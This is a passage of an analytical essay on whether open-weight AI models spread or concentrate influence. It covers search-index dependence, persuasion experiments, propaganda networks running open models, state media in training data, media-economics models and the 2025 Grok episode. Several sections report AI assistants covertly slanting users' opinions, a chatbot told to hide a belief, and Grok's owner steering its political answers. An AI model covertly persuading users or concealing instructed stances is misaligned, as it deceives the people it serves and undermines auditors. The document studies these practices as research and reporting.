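Common Crawl, the free web archive that many AI developers train on, dates from 2007 and typically collects two to three billion pages a month. Britain's competition authority reported in 2020 that Google's index held 500 to 600 billion pages and Microsoft's 100 to 200 billion. A small collection can still answer popular questions, but it will miss many local and recent pages. Common Crawl has had far more influence on AI than on search.

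YaCy, which dates from 2003, comes closest to a search engine without a controlling company. Each user's computer collects some pages and shares part of the index with the others. Nobody can sell the index or change everyone's ranking. But the index covers only the pages that volunteers' computers have collected, and YaCy has always had very few users.

The Open Web Index is a more recent attempt, with €8.5 million from the European Union. Fourteen European research centres and other partners began work on it in 2022 and opened a pilot version to outside developers in June 2025. In 2021 alone, Google paid well over two thousand times the project's budget to be the default search engine. Google also had about nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, according to the 2024 ruling in *US v. Google*. The court later ordered Google to share some of its index and usage data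 with qualified competitors.

Most small search engines have therefore licensed results from Microsoft. DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant all used Bing for many or most of their web results, although each had its own brand and privacy rules. In May 2024 a fault at Bing disrupted DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and ChatGPT's web search. Counting these services as separate sources would greatly overstate how many indexes the public was using.

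Microsoft raised its prices sharply in 2023. In May 2025 it announced that on August 11 it would close its standard Bing search interface, which let other companies' software request results. Large customers with their own contracts, such as DuckDuckGo, kept their access. Smaller search engines and researchers had about three months to find another supplier. Microsoft suggested a service that passes Bing's results to AI agents, but it doesn't supply the plain list of links that a search engine needs.

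Some customers could turn to Brave or the British company Mojeek, which have their own indexes. Ecosia and Qwant had already set up a joint company in 2024 to build a European index, and they began using the index for some searches in France in 2025. The closure gave these companies and others a reason to invest in independent indexes, so there may eventually be more real alternatives. In the meantime, small companies that couldn't afford to build an index were worse off.

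### How far the comparison applies to language models

The most important difference between browsers and language models is that a browser mostly displays other people's words, while a model composes the answer itself. Even if 82% of desktop users have browsers built on Google's code, Google doesn't decide what a newspaper publishes about conscription. If 82% of people's answers came from one base model and most of its stance survived modification, its developer could influence what they read on every subject. Browser users have tolerated a concentrated market, but for this reason that isn't much reassurance about models.

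The problem behind the Manifest V3 dispute, on the other hand, is probably worse for browsers than for models. A browser without recent security fixes soon becomes dangerous to use, so Brave has to keep taking Google's updates, including those that remove features. A newspaper can use the same downloaded weights for years, because the developer can't alter them. The facts in the model go out of date, and the newspaper may want the developer's next model, but it can choose when to switch.

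When Microsoft closed Bing's interface, it could withdraw search results from its customers because it had never given them the index. The owner of a closed model has the same power over companies that build on it. An open-weight release protects those companies by giving them their own copy of the model.

But changing a model's behavior can be harder than changing a browser's. A programmer can search Chromium's code for the line that sets the default search engine and replace it. There is no similar line in a model's weights that determines how it answers questions about conscription, so someone modifying the model will probably leave those answers unchanged unless they think to test them.

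Running costs also make it harder for small organisations to offer a chatbot than a browser. When someone opens a page in Firefox, their own computer does the work and Mozilla pays almost nothing, but a chatbot's owner usually pays for the computing behind each answer. At a tenth of a cent per answer, a million questions a day would cost about $365,000 a year, not counting salaries. A small model that runs on the user's phone avoids this expense, but it usually stores less information and makes more mistakes. Mozilla struggled to find an independent source of income even without this cost, so a civic group with a popular chatbot may well struggle more.

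Compatibility probably matters less for AI models than for browsers. Websites and extensions have to work with the dominant browser, which is why even Firefox adopted Manifest V3. Most models accept and return ordinary text, which makes it easier for a new developer to win customers from the leading one.

Android's lesson about distribution applies most directly to AI models. An assistant on a phone needs permission to open from the side button, read the calendar or answer messages, and the company that makes the phone's operating system can refuse it. Releasing a model's weights openly doesn't secure that permission, just as Android's open code didn't get Huawei's customers the Play Store.

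The shortage of search indexes also affects open models directly. An assistant has to look up anything that happened after its training, such as yesterday's vote on conscription. A newspaper that builds its assistant on an open model can supply its own articles, but for the rest of the web the assistant still depends on the few companies with a large index.

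## What open models give to propagandists, parties and governments

Arguments for open release usually cite newspapers, doctors and civic groups that adapt a model for their own readers or patients. Intelligence services, political parties and governments can download the same files. If they could persuade few people before, open release may spread influence to them, even if that is unwelcome. Experiments suggest that a small group with an open model can now argue very persuasively, but investigations of real propaganda networks suggest that the main difficulty is still getting people to listen.

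### Making a small open model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models change people's minds. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, from a tiny Qwen model to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference in final ratings between the people it argued with and a control group that had no such conversation.

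Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing, so size alone gives a small advantage to the few companies that can afford to train the largest ones. The final stages of training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make two versions of the open model Llama 3.1 more persuasive, one small enough for a laptop and the other about fifty times larger. Fine-tuning them on some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. Adding a reward model increased persuasion by 2.3 points on average. At every turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would most change the listener's mind. The small model went from about 6 points to about 9, level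 with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The paper concludes that even people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on closed models. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's paid service, and OpenAI could have refused. A propagandist could probably train an open model to do the same job, but would still need thousands of conversations with people who had reported their opinions before and after.

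Newer open models may be persuasive without the extra help. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with Claude Sonnet 5, a closed one. Each model argued with people about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One conversation with DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary), and one with Claude moved them by 0.82. Part of that gap could be due to chance.

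### AI against professional persuaders

A small party usually has few skilled advocates and can't afford to hire many. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could stand in for such advocates. In 18,978 text conversations, AI models and people tried to persuade members of the British public. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

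AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The advantage came mostly from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. All the models tested were closed, but open models also write quickly, so they probably share much of the advantage. A party with no canvassers could then argue with voters about as well as a party with a thousand, if voters were willing to chat with its model.

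### When nobody asked for an argument

Most persuasion experiments take people's willingness to chat for granted, because researchers pay them to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other standard features, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it.

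For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an ordinary assistant for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third group used only the ordinary assistant.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the covert shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect may have been zero.

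One reason is that 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations. Even among people who saw the argument, the estimated effect was just 0.068. The covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

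A smaller test on the same platform is more relevant to open models. The researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. This resembles a user asking about a subject on which a model has inherited its developer's stance, because in both cases the model doesn't have to steer the conversation to the subject.

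| How the slant reached people | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Assistant mentioned basic income when it could, over eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Participants discussed social media with an assistant that favoured it | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The comparison is rough because the subjects and questions differ, but a slanted answer to a question someone asks seems to have several times the effect of an argument slipped into other conversations. About 60% of the shift on social media remained three weeks later.

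### Why an audience matters more than an argument

Suppose an assistant with ten million users covertly produces the 1-point shift, which changes 100,000 people's answers. Even with the 21-point shift, a party arguing openly through its own copy of an open model would need about 480,000 people to have the conversation to change as many. People who volunteer to talk to a party's chatbot tend to agree with the party already, so the real number would be higher.

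The experiments therefore support the conclusion that open release spreads the ability to persuade but does much less to spread access to an audience. A group with little money can now run a model that argues about as well as some leading closed ones. But the owner of a popular assistant can reach millions of people without having to get them to listen to an argument.

The owner also risks detection in a way that a small party doesn't. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect subtler changes by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. The researchers gave their own assistant deliberately restrained instructions, and a determined company might achieve more by retraining the model itself.

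### Influence operations that run their own models

CopyCop, a Russian group of fake news websites, is the best-documented propaganda network with its own copy of an open model. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The network set up at least 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025, many posing as local news outlets in France, Germany and the United States. It probably writes most of the sites' articles with modified copies of Meta's Llama 3, running on its own servers that the GRU reportedly helped pay for.

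Using open models made Dougan and the GRU independent of the companies that sell access to closed ones. Those companies can refuse a request or close an account, but Meta can't take back a copy of Llama that someone has downloaded. However, copies modified to stop refusing requests can follow instructions less reliably. Some of the published articles still contained the model's comments on its own task.

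Dougan also complained at a public event in Moscow that Western models were biased and made poor tools for promoting Russian news. He had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to retrain them on. This is one man's opinion, but it suggests that a base model's slant can hinder even someone determined to replace it.

Of 35 CopyCop sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or come up on social media. Recorded Future still considers the network's impact significant, because pro-Russian influencers pass on selected stories. On a 1-to-6 scale of how far such stories spread, CopyCop's regularly reach 3 or 4 and have reached 5. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone believed the stories. The influencers already had followers, so the model helped the network produce more text but brought in little of its audience.

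A closed model's refusal to help with a propaganda campaign may not stop it. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the campaign as part of a programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local machines.

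The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. The most popular video that OpenAI's investigators found had four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. They probably missed some posts, since the user reported that social networks had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI sells closed models and has an interest in showing that its refusals matter, but its refusal didn't stop this campaign, and a lack of followers did far more to limit it.

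The same OpenAI document describes Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to write and translate posts. OpenAI could ban Rybar, and eventually did, while nobody could take away the models the Chinese police had. Rybar's posts still spread much further than the ones about Takaichi because it had built an audience, including about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. Among posts written in a single batch, some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI thinks the accounts' popularity was probably the main reason.

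Private companies do this kind of work too. The Chinese firm GoLaxy used tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model to create fake online personas, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), which describes leaked company documents about operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Brett Benson, a political scientist who helped find the documents, said in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) that cost, scale and labour no longer limit propaganda as they once did. That may be true of producing propaganda, but the documents come from a company that sells such services, so they are better evidence of what it offers than of how many people in Taiwan changed their minds.

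Propagandists don't always need open models. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. One of Mistral's small open models repeated or exaggerated the claim in about 91% of its responses, and two DeepSeek models did so in 62% and 67%. Among closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 9%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.5%. The main advantage of an open model for a propagandist may therefore be that no company can monitor how they use it or cut off their access.

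These models don't help everyone equally. All but one of the Chinese models in this test complied less often when the claim was factually grounded but critical of China, with compliance 55 to 78 percentage points lower than for harmless political claims. A dissident from Hong Kong would have to modify one of these models before it was as useful to her as it already is to a propagandist in Moscow.

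These cases are weak evidence that open release gives influence to people who had little. Russia's military intelligence and China's police already had money and staff. They gained independence from foreign companies, most of them American. This increases the number of groups that control what AI models write, but for now few people read the text that most of these groups control.

### Parties and political camps

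A party might want a chatbot that argues for its candidate, and developers of closed models don't always allow that. In January 2024, supporters of Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination, launched a chatbot that imitated him. The start-up Delphi had built it with ChatGPT. OpenAI, whose rules banned political campaigning, suspended Delphi's account.

One of the supporters told the *Washington Post* that he had asked Delphi to keep the chatbot running on open models instead of ChatGPT. It stayed up briefly without ChatGPT before Delphi took it down. With open models, OpenAI no longer decided whether the chatbot could run, but that decision went to Delphi rather than to the campaign.

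Closed models can serve a political camp too, if their owners agree. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune one of its models to give conservative answers, for less than $300. In August 2025 Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, added a search assistant that runs on Perplexity's technology. Through Perplexity, Truth Social can choose which websites the answers draw on without having to train or host a model. It also already had an audience, unlike the Phillips campaign's chatbot.

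Open weights matter most to parties that AI companies turn away. A mainstream party can usually rent a model and write a system prompt for it. A party refused by every large AI company can still run its own model, but app stores, social networks and search engines may all refuse to carry it.

### National models on foreign bases

Governments and national research programmes also adapt models made in other countries. Singapore's national AI programme makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It has built versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. In December 2025, Ukraine's digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar chose Gemma as the base for a national model.

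Singapore gained control over how a model handles Malay and Tamil, which had been up to developers that treated them as minor languages. It can also switch to a different base for its next version, as it has done before. Alibaba also gained, because a public institution now brings its model, Qwen, to users who might never have chosen a Chinese assistant. If the Singaporean team tests mainly for language skills, much of Qwen's outlook on other subjects may remain in the Singaporean model. Ukraine's choice of an American base over a Chinese one would present the same problem with an American model's outlook.

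Countries that train their own models can decide what goes into them, whereas someone who starts with an existing model such as Qwen or Gemma can add training data but can't remove any. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model from the Latvian company Tilde, which filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data. Russian law also punishes some opinions, such as support for gay rights, so the company filtered Russian text on certain topics even if it didn't come from state media. The paper cites the Latvian media regulator's decisions to block sites linked to the Russian state. Control over how the training data covers those subjects passed from the Russian government to Tilde, with some help from the regulator.

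### Why governments promote their own models

Chinese officials present open release as a way to share technology. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the same conference a year later, China promised to share data that would help dozens of developing countries build their own systems.

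Pierson and Wang, in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, report that China's National Data Administration published a plan in 2026 to make the country a data power by the end of 2028. The plan calls for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, such as manufacturing and self-driving cars, and for sharing them abroad. Much of the plan has little to do with politics. Chinese developers are short of good training data, partly because government departments and companies don't share what they have.

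Critics see a political purpose as well. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Pierson and Wang that exporting data would give authoritarian states more power to dictate a chatbot's values. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council said the overall aim was to make the world safer for the Communist Party. There is some direct evidence for this view in WanJuan, a large free dataset from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory designed it to match "mainstream Chinese values" and offers it in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese as well as Chinese.

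The United States also wants its models to spread. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes open models, and that month it also set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The two policies would give the United States different kinds of influence. A government that downloads an open American model can keep and alter it whatever Washington later decides, while one that buys the whole package continues to depend on American suppliers.

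Both governments seem to expect that foreign developers will keep enough of a model's original outlook, or form enough of a habit of using that country's technology, to make open release worthwhile. If almost none of the outlook survives in the developers' versions on the subjects that governments care about, the remaining benefit is mostly commercial.

### State media in the training data

A government can affect models without releasing any. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the Chinese part of a large open training dataset for text that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The search found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only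 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official sources would miss most of them.

To see whether such text changes a model, the researchers trained an open Llama 2 model further on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The effect of scripted articles is probably smaller in practice, because they are likely to change a model more when it trains on them separately at the end than when they are scattered among billions of others.

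The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders, closed commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, described the government more favourably in that language where the state had more control over the media. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it from state media no better than publishing them.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the main web datasets comes from state media, counting both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters began blocking web crawlers. But all state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The share is far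 higher in some smaller languages, at 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

State media can also affect a model's answers after training, when the model looks up sources. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles the model was given, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners. The distributor usually chooses which sources an assistant searches, so the distributor can prevent this more easily than it can change what the model learned in training.

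### Intentions and results

Some governments and their allies want to influence what models say. WanJuan's makers deliberately chose its political values, and Dougan has talked openly about training AI on the Russian point of view. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and Quelle and colleagues note that some researchers think the network aimed to contaminate training data and chatbots' answers.

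The best evidence of an effect, however, concerns text that governments probably wrote for human readers rather than for AI models. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been "indirect and unintentional". China's newspapers were repeating official scripts long before anyone trained a chatbot on them. Deliberate efforts to influence models are newer, and there is less evidence that they have worked. Pierson and Wang, for example, name no foreign developer that has trained a model on WanJuan.

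For a slanted dataset to change someone's opinion, a developer has to use the data, the slant has to survive later training, and the person has to ask about the subject and be persuaded by the answer. Researchers have tested each step separately, but not the whole sequence. The experiment on social media suggests that the answers can be reasonably persuasive. The earlier steps may be easier in languages such as Uyghur and Belarusian, because state media supplies a much larger share of their web text than of English web text.

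## Whether the freedom to copy a model restrains its dominant provider

Few people get answers about public affairs from modified open models, but those models could still affect the leading assistants' answers. A provider that slants its answers may lose users to a rival, and a free model makes a rival cheaper to set up. If the risk of losing users deters the leading providers from slanting their answers, open release limits their influence.

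Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, makes this argument about prices, drawing on the theory of contestable markets, in which a dominant firm behaves competitively as long as its customers have a cheap and credible alternative. Alderson expects that if the leading developers raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch to open models. But the threat of switching may not deter a provider from slanting its model's answers, because customers who would notice a price rise at once may never notice the slant.

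If the dominant model is open, its users can switch to an exact copy, such as last year's version, which lacks the slant added this year. Outsiders can't copy a closed model, so its users would have to switch to a different model that is about as good.

### What people would use without open models

Releasing a model openly increases the number of parties controlling the answers only if the audience would otherwise have relied on fewer parties. This is the fourth premise of the argument for dispersal. Some evidence for it comes from one marketplace for models, where open models' share changes with their price and capability relative to closed ones, according to research by Demirer and colleagues cited in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). This suggests that customers there treat the two as substitutes, and that many users of open models would otherwise have rented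 a closed one. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models.

This resembles case A, in which an open model takes users from closed assistants. The marketplace data can't show how often case B happens, because an organisation that gave up training its own model when it found a free one wouldn't appear in it as a lost competitor. The customers are also mostly software companies, so the premise has better support for business use than for what the public reads.

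### Why many outlets are harder to silence

Economists have studied a similar restraint in the news media. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, ask when a government can pay the media to suppress a story. Suppose several newspapers have learned that ministers hid the cost of conscription. Readers want the story and will bring in revenue *a*, which the papers that print it share equally. The argument then runs as follows:

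1. If all the other papers keep quiet, the last one can print alone and earn the whole of *a*. The government must therefore offer every paper at least *a*, rather than the small share it would earn if they all printed.
2. Favours are an inefficient way to pay. A favour worth 1 to the paper costs the government *τ*, so each paper's silence costs *τa*.
3. One paper is enough to inform all voters, so the government has to buy all *n* papers or none. The total cost is *nτa*.
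4. The government pays only if staying in office is worth more than that. If office is worth *r*, it can capture the media when *n* is smaller than *r*/(*τa*).

With *r* = 100, *τ* = 2 and *a* = 10, silencing each paper costs 20, so the government can afford to silence four but not six.

In Besley and Prat's theory, new outlets can also enter the market at a fixed cost. The cheaper it is to enter, the more outlets there are and the harder they are to capture. Free weights reduce the cost of starting an assistant, so in this theory they make capture harder even if each new assistant is small.

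Data from 88 countries fit the theory. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the president or prime minister had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Leaders who stay in power for decades may close newspapers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, find both parts of the mechanism in the case of the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government history of the Vietnam War. In 1971, a court stopped the *New York Times* from publishing them. Three television networks then turned the documents down, but the *Washington Post* accepted them, partly because it could have the story to itself. The government's lawyer agreed that once a paper had printed something, it was useless to stop others from repeating it.

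A government has to pay each outlet it bribes, but if it threatens a severe enough punishment, it may never have to carry it out, so it could silence any number of outlets with little extra effort. China's rules for AI services are closer to a threat than a bribe, because a company that fails the political tests can't launch. Another ten Chinese assistants would probably do little to weaken those rules.

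The theory also assumes that each outlet has the story and can decide to print it, but ten assistants built on one base model may not have it. If ministers persuade the developer to leave the subject out of training, they need to pay only the developer instead of ten outlets. In the example above, suppressing the story in ten independent assistants would cost 200, twice what office is worth, while paying one developer might cost 20 or less. Gentzkow and Shapiro make the same point about newspapers, which add little to competition if they "reprint the same wire stories".

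A bribe paid to the developer in the week of a vote on conscription could change all ten assistants if they rented a closed model, but none of them if they ran on downloaded copies. Open release therefore protects the public much better against pressure on the developer after release than against a slant already in the weights.

Many assistants also can't do the reporting that a newspaper does. In Besley and Prat's model, when outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, a few invest heavily and the rest find out little, so the government only needs to bribe those few. An assistant that employs no reporters is like the outlets that find out little. It can tell people about the hidden cost of conscription only after a newspaper has uncovered it.

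### When competition reduces slant, and when it divides the audience

Slant can also come from what readers want. *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), an earlier paper by Gentzkow and Shapiro, argues that because readers usually can't check a report themselves, they judge a source partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe. Even a source that only wants to seem accurate therefore has a reason to tell readers what they expect. It has less reason to do so if readers can later find out that it was wrong. Competition helps because a rival may publish the truth.

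By this reasoning, competition should discipline an assistant that misreports the result of a vote, because readers soon learn the correct result. It should have much less effect on what an assistant says about whether conscription is fair, because no later event settles that question. If the rivals share a base model, they may also repeat the same error, and then none would expose it.

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. A reader's satisfaction with a newspaper is

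*ū* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*,

where *ū* is the basic value of getting news, *s* is the slant, *n* is what the paper reports, *b* is what the reader believes and *P* is the price. The numbers *χ* and *φ* measure how much the reader dislikes slant and how much she dislikes contradiction. If all readers share the belief *b* and the facts are *d*, the most profitable slant is

*s* = *φ*(*b* − *d*)/(*χ* + *φ*).

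If *φ* and *χ* are equal, the newspaper reports the midpoint between the facts and what its readers believe. A second newspaper chooses the same slant, so competition drives the price to zero without reducing the bias. This is a reason not to assume that open models make answers more honest because they push prices down.

The result changes when readers disagree with one another. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 (strongly against conscription) to +1 (strongly for it), the facts are at 0, and *φ* and *χ* are still equal. A single newspaper reports 0 to suit readers in the middle. Two newspapers report −0.75 and +0.75, because each slants towards a point beyond its most extreme reader, at −1.5 or +1.5. They move apart to avoid competing on price. Many assistants are free to use, so they may face less of this pressure to be extreme.

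Someone who reads both newspapers can still piece together the facts, since each prints what the other leaves out. But comparing two assistants built on the same model won't recover a fact that the model never learned.

It also depends on a newspaper giving everyone the same text, whereas an assistant can give different users different answers. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Scripted users revealed a randomly chosen political identity in small talk and then asked for an opinion. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored the views of every kind of user, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost no one else. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so the systems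 that held back on abortion did so because of a policy, not because they were unable to take a position.

One company can therefore slant its answers differently for two camps, as Mullainathan and Shleifer expected two newspapers to do. Neither camp sees the other's answers, and a user who is happy to hear her own opinion repeated has no reason to switch to an open rival.

### What it takes to lose users

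An owner who wants to push an opinion of its own, rather than its users', has more to fear. The fraction of users it loses is roughly

the share who notice × the share of those who mind × the share of those with a good enough alternative × the share of those who move.

As a made-up example, suppose 30% of users notice a slant, half of those mind, 80% of those have an alternative they consider good enough, and a third of those switch. The provider loses 4% of its users. If a new open model gives everyone a good enough alternative, the loss rises to 5%. Without any other assistant, the same open model would have raised the loss from zero to 5%. Open models therefore restrain a provider most where it has no closed rivals, perhaps in a country where the others don't operate.

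Even then, the loss may not be enough to restrain the provider. If it has 100 million users who each bring in $20 a year, losing 4% of them costs it $80 million a year. A very rich owner might think influence over the remaining 96 million was worth that much.

### Grok in 2025

The best-known case of an owner changing an assistant's politics is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

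The *New York Times* later tested Grok on 41 political questions, using the system prompts xAI had given it on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. In May 2025 Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In July, after xAI told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. By July 11 more than half of its answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. Evidently Musk could change Grok's politics quickly but could not control exactly how its answers on each issue would move.

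By July 8 users were complaining that Grok had tilted to the right, Fortune (2025) reported. That same day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, and that it published the new system prompt. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also admitted that Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering some open-ended questions, and changed the prompt again.

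Grok's users had several good assistants to move to, but the available figures show growth:

- Daily downloads of Grok's iPhone app rose from 52,000 to 197,000 by the middle of July, according to MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*.
- The app's monthly revenue rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August, according to Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer*.
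- Its share of the American data firm Apptopia's chatbot app market reached 15.2% in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier, as Fortune (2026) reported.

xAI released Grok 4 and a set of AI companions that same July, so these figures don't show that people liked the slant. Downloads also don't count the people who left, or those who use Grok inside Musk's social network, X. But if users punished xAI, the loss was small enough for new features to hide it.

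Public embarrassment seems to have restrained the company more than the loss of users did. xAI quickly withdrew the instructions that had caused a scandal, but the quieter shift continued. On July 15 it restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. Timoneda found that Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the later Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

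Evidence from newspapers suggests that such owners are unusual. Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant?*, found that readers' preferences explained about 20% of the differences in slant between American dailies, and the owner's identity explained far less. Most owners apparently sell readers what they want to read. The freedom to leave matters when an owner doesn't, and it had no visible effect with Grok.

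xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions, and its answers to the *Times*'s questions were much more neutral. Another company could have offered the public an assistant just as capable as Grok and without the slant. But it would have depended on xAI's permission, which it wouldn't have needed if it had the weights.

### What auditors can detect with and without the weights

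Few users would spot a change subtler than Grok's, so the restraint depends on auditors. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a test that uses only an assistant's answers. The auditor asks a fixed set of general questions many times, waits, and asks them again. A program uses an embedding model to measure how far the average answer has moved. It then shuffles the old and new answers together thousands of times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

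When Kröger and Barkett changed Grok 4's system prompt themselves, the test detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged cases. In a harder version, they used system prompts to tell three other models to believe a political conspiracy theory but not mention it, then asked only general political questions. The test missed one of 186 changes.

A weekly check on one topic would still raise two or three false alarms a year at the test's 5% threshold. The test also needs answers from before the change, so it can't find a slant present from the beginning. It shows that something changed, and a person then has to decide whether the change was political. In Timoneda's comparison of Grok versions, Grok's average position stayed flat while its treatment of liberals and conservatives diverged, so an auditor who always asks as the same neutral user could miss the divergence.

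Auditors can do more if they have the weights. They can keep every version and compare them years later, whereas a company can retire a closed model at any time. They can run the model without a hidden system prompt or filter to find out whether a stance comes from training. With closed systems, Timoneda writes, an outsider usually can't tell which step produced the behaviour. Auditors with the weights can also examine a model's internal activity, which is how Jiralerspong and Bricken found the pattern linked to American exceptionalism in Llama.

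Privacy also helps auditors. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a hosted service may expose people's questions to the provider, while downloaded weights allow a local audit. A company that can recognise an auditor's questions could answer them more carefully than it answers the public's, but it can't do this when the model runs on the auditor's own computer.

None of this reveals the training data, or the instructions and search sources that a distributor adds. Open weights also make only the open model easier to audit, so studying Qwen does not help anyone audit ChatGPT.

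### Whether the alternative is good enough

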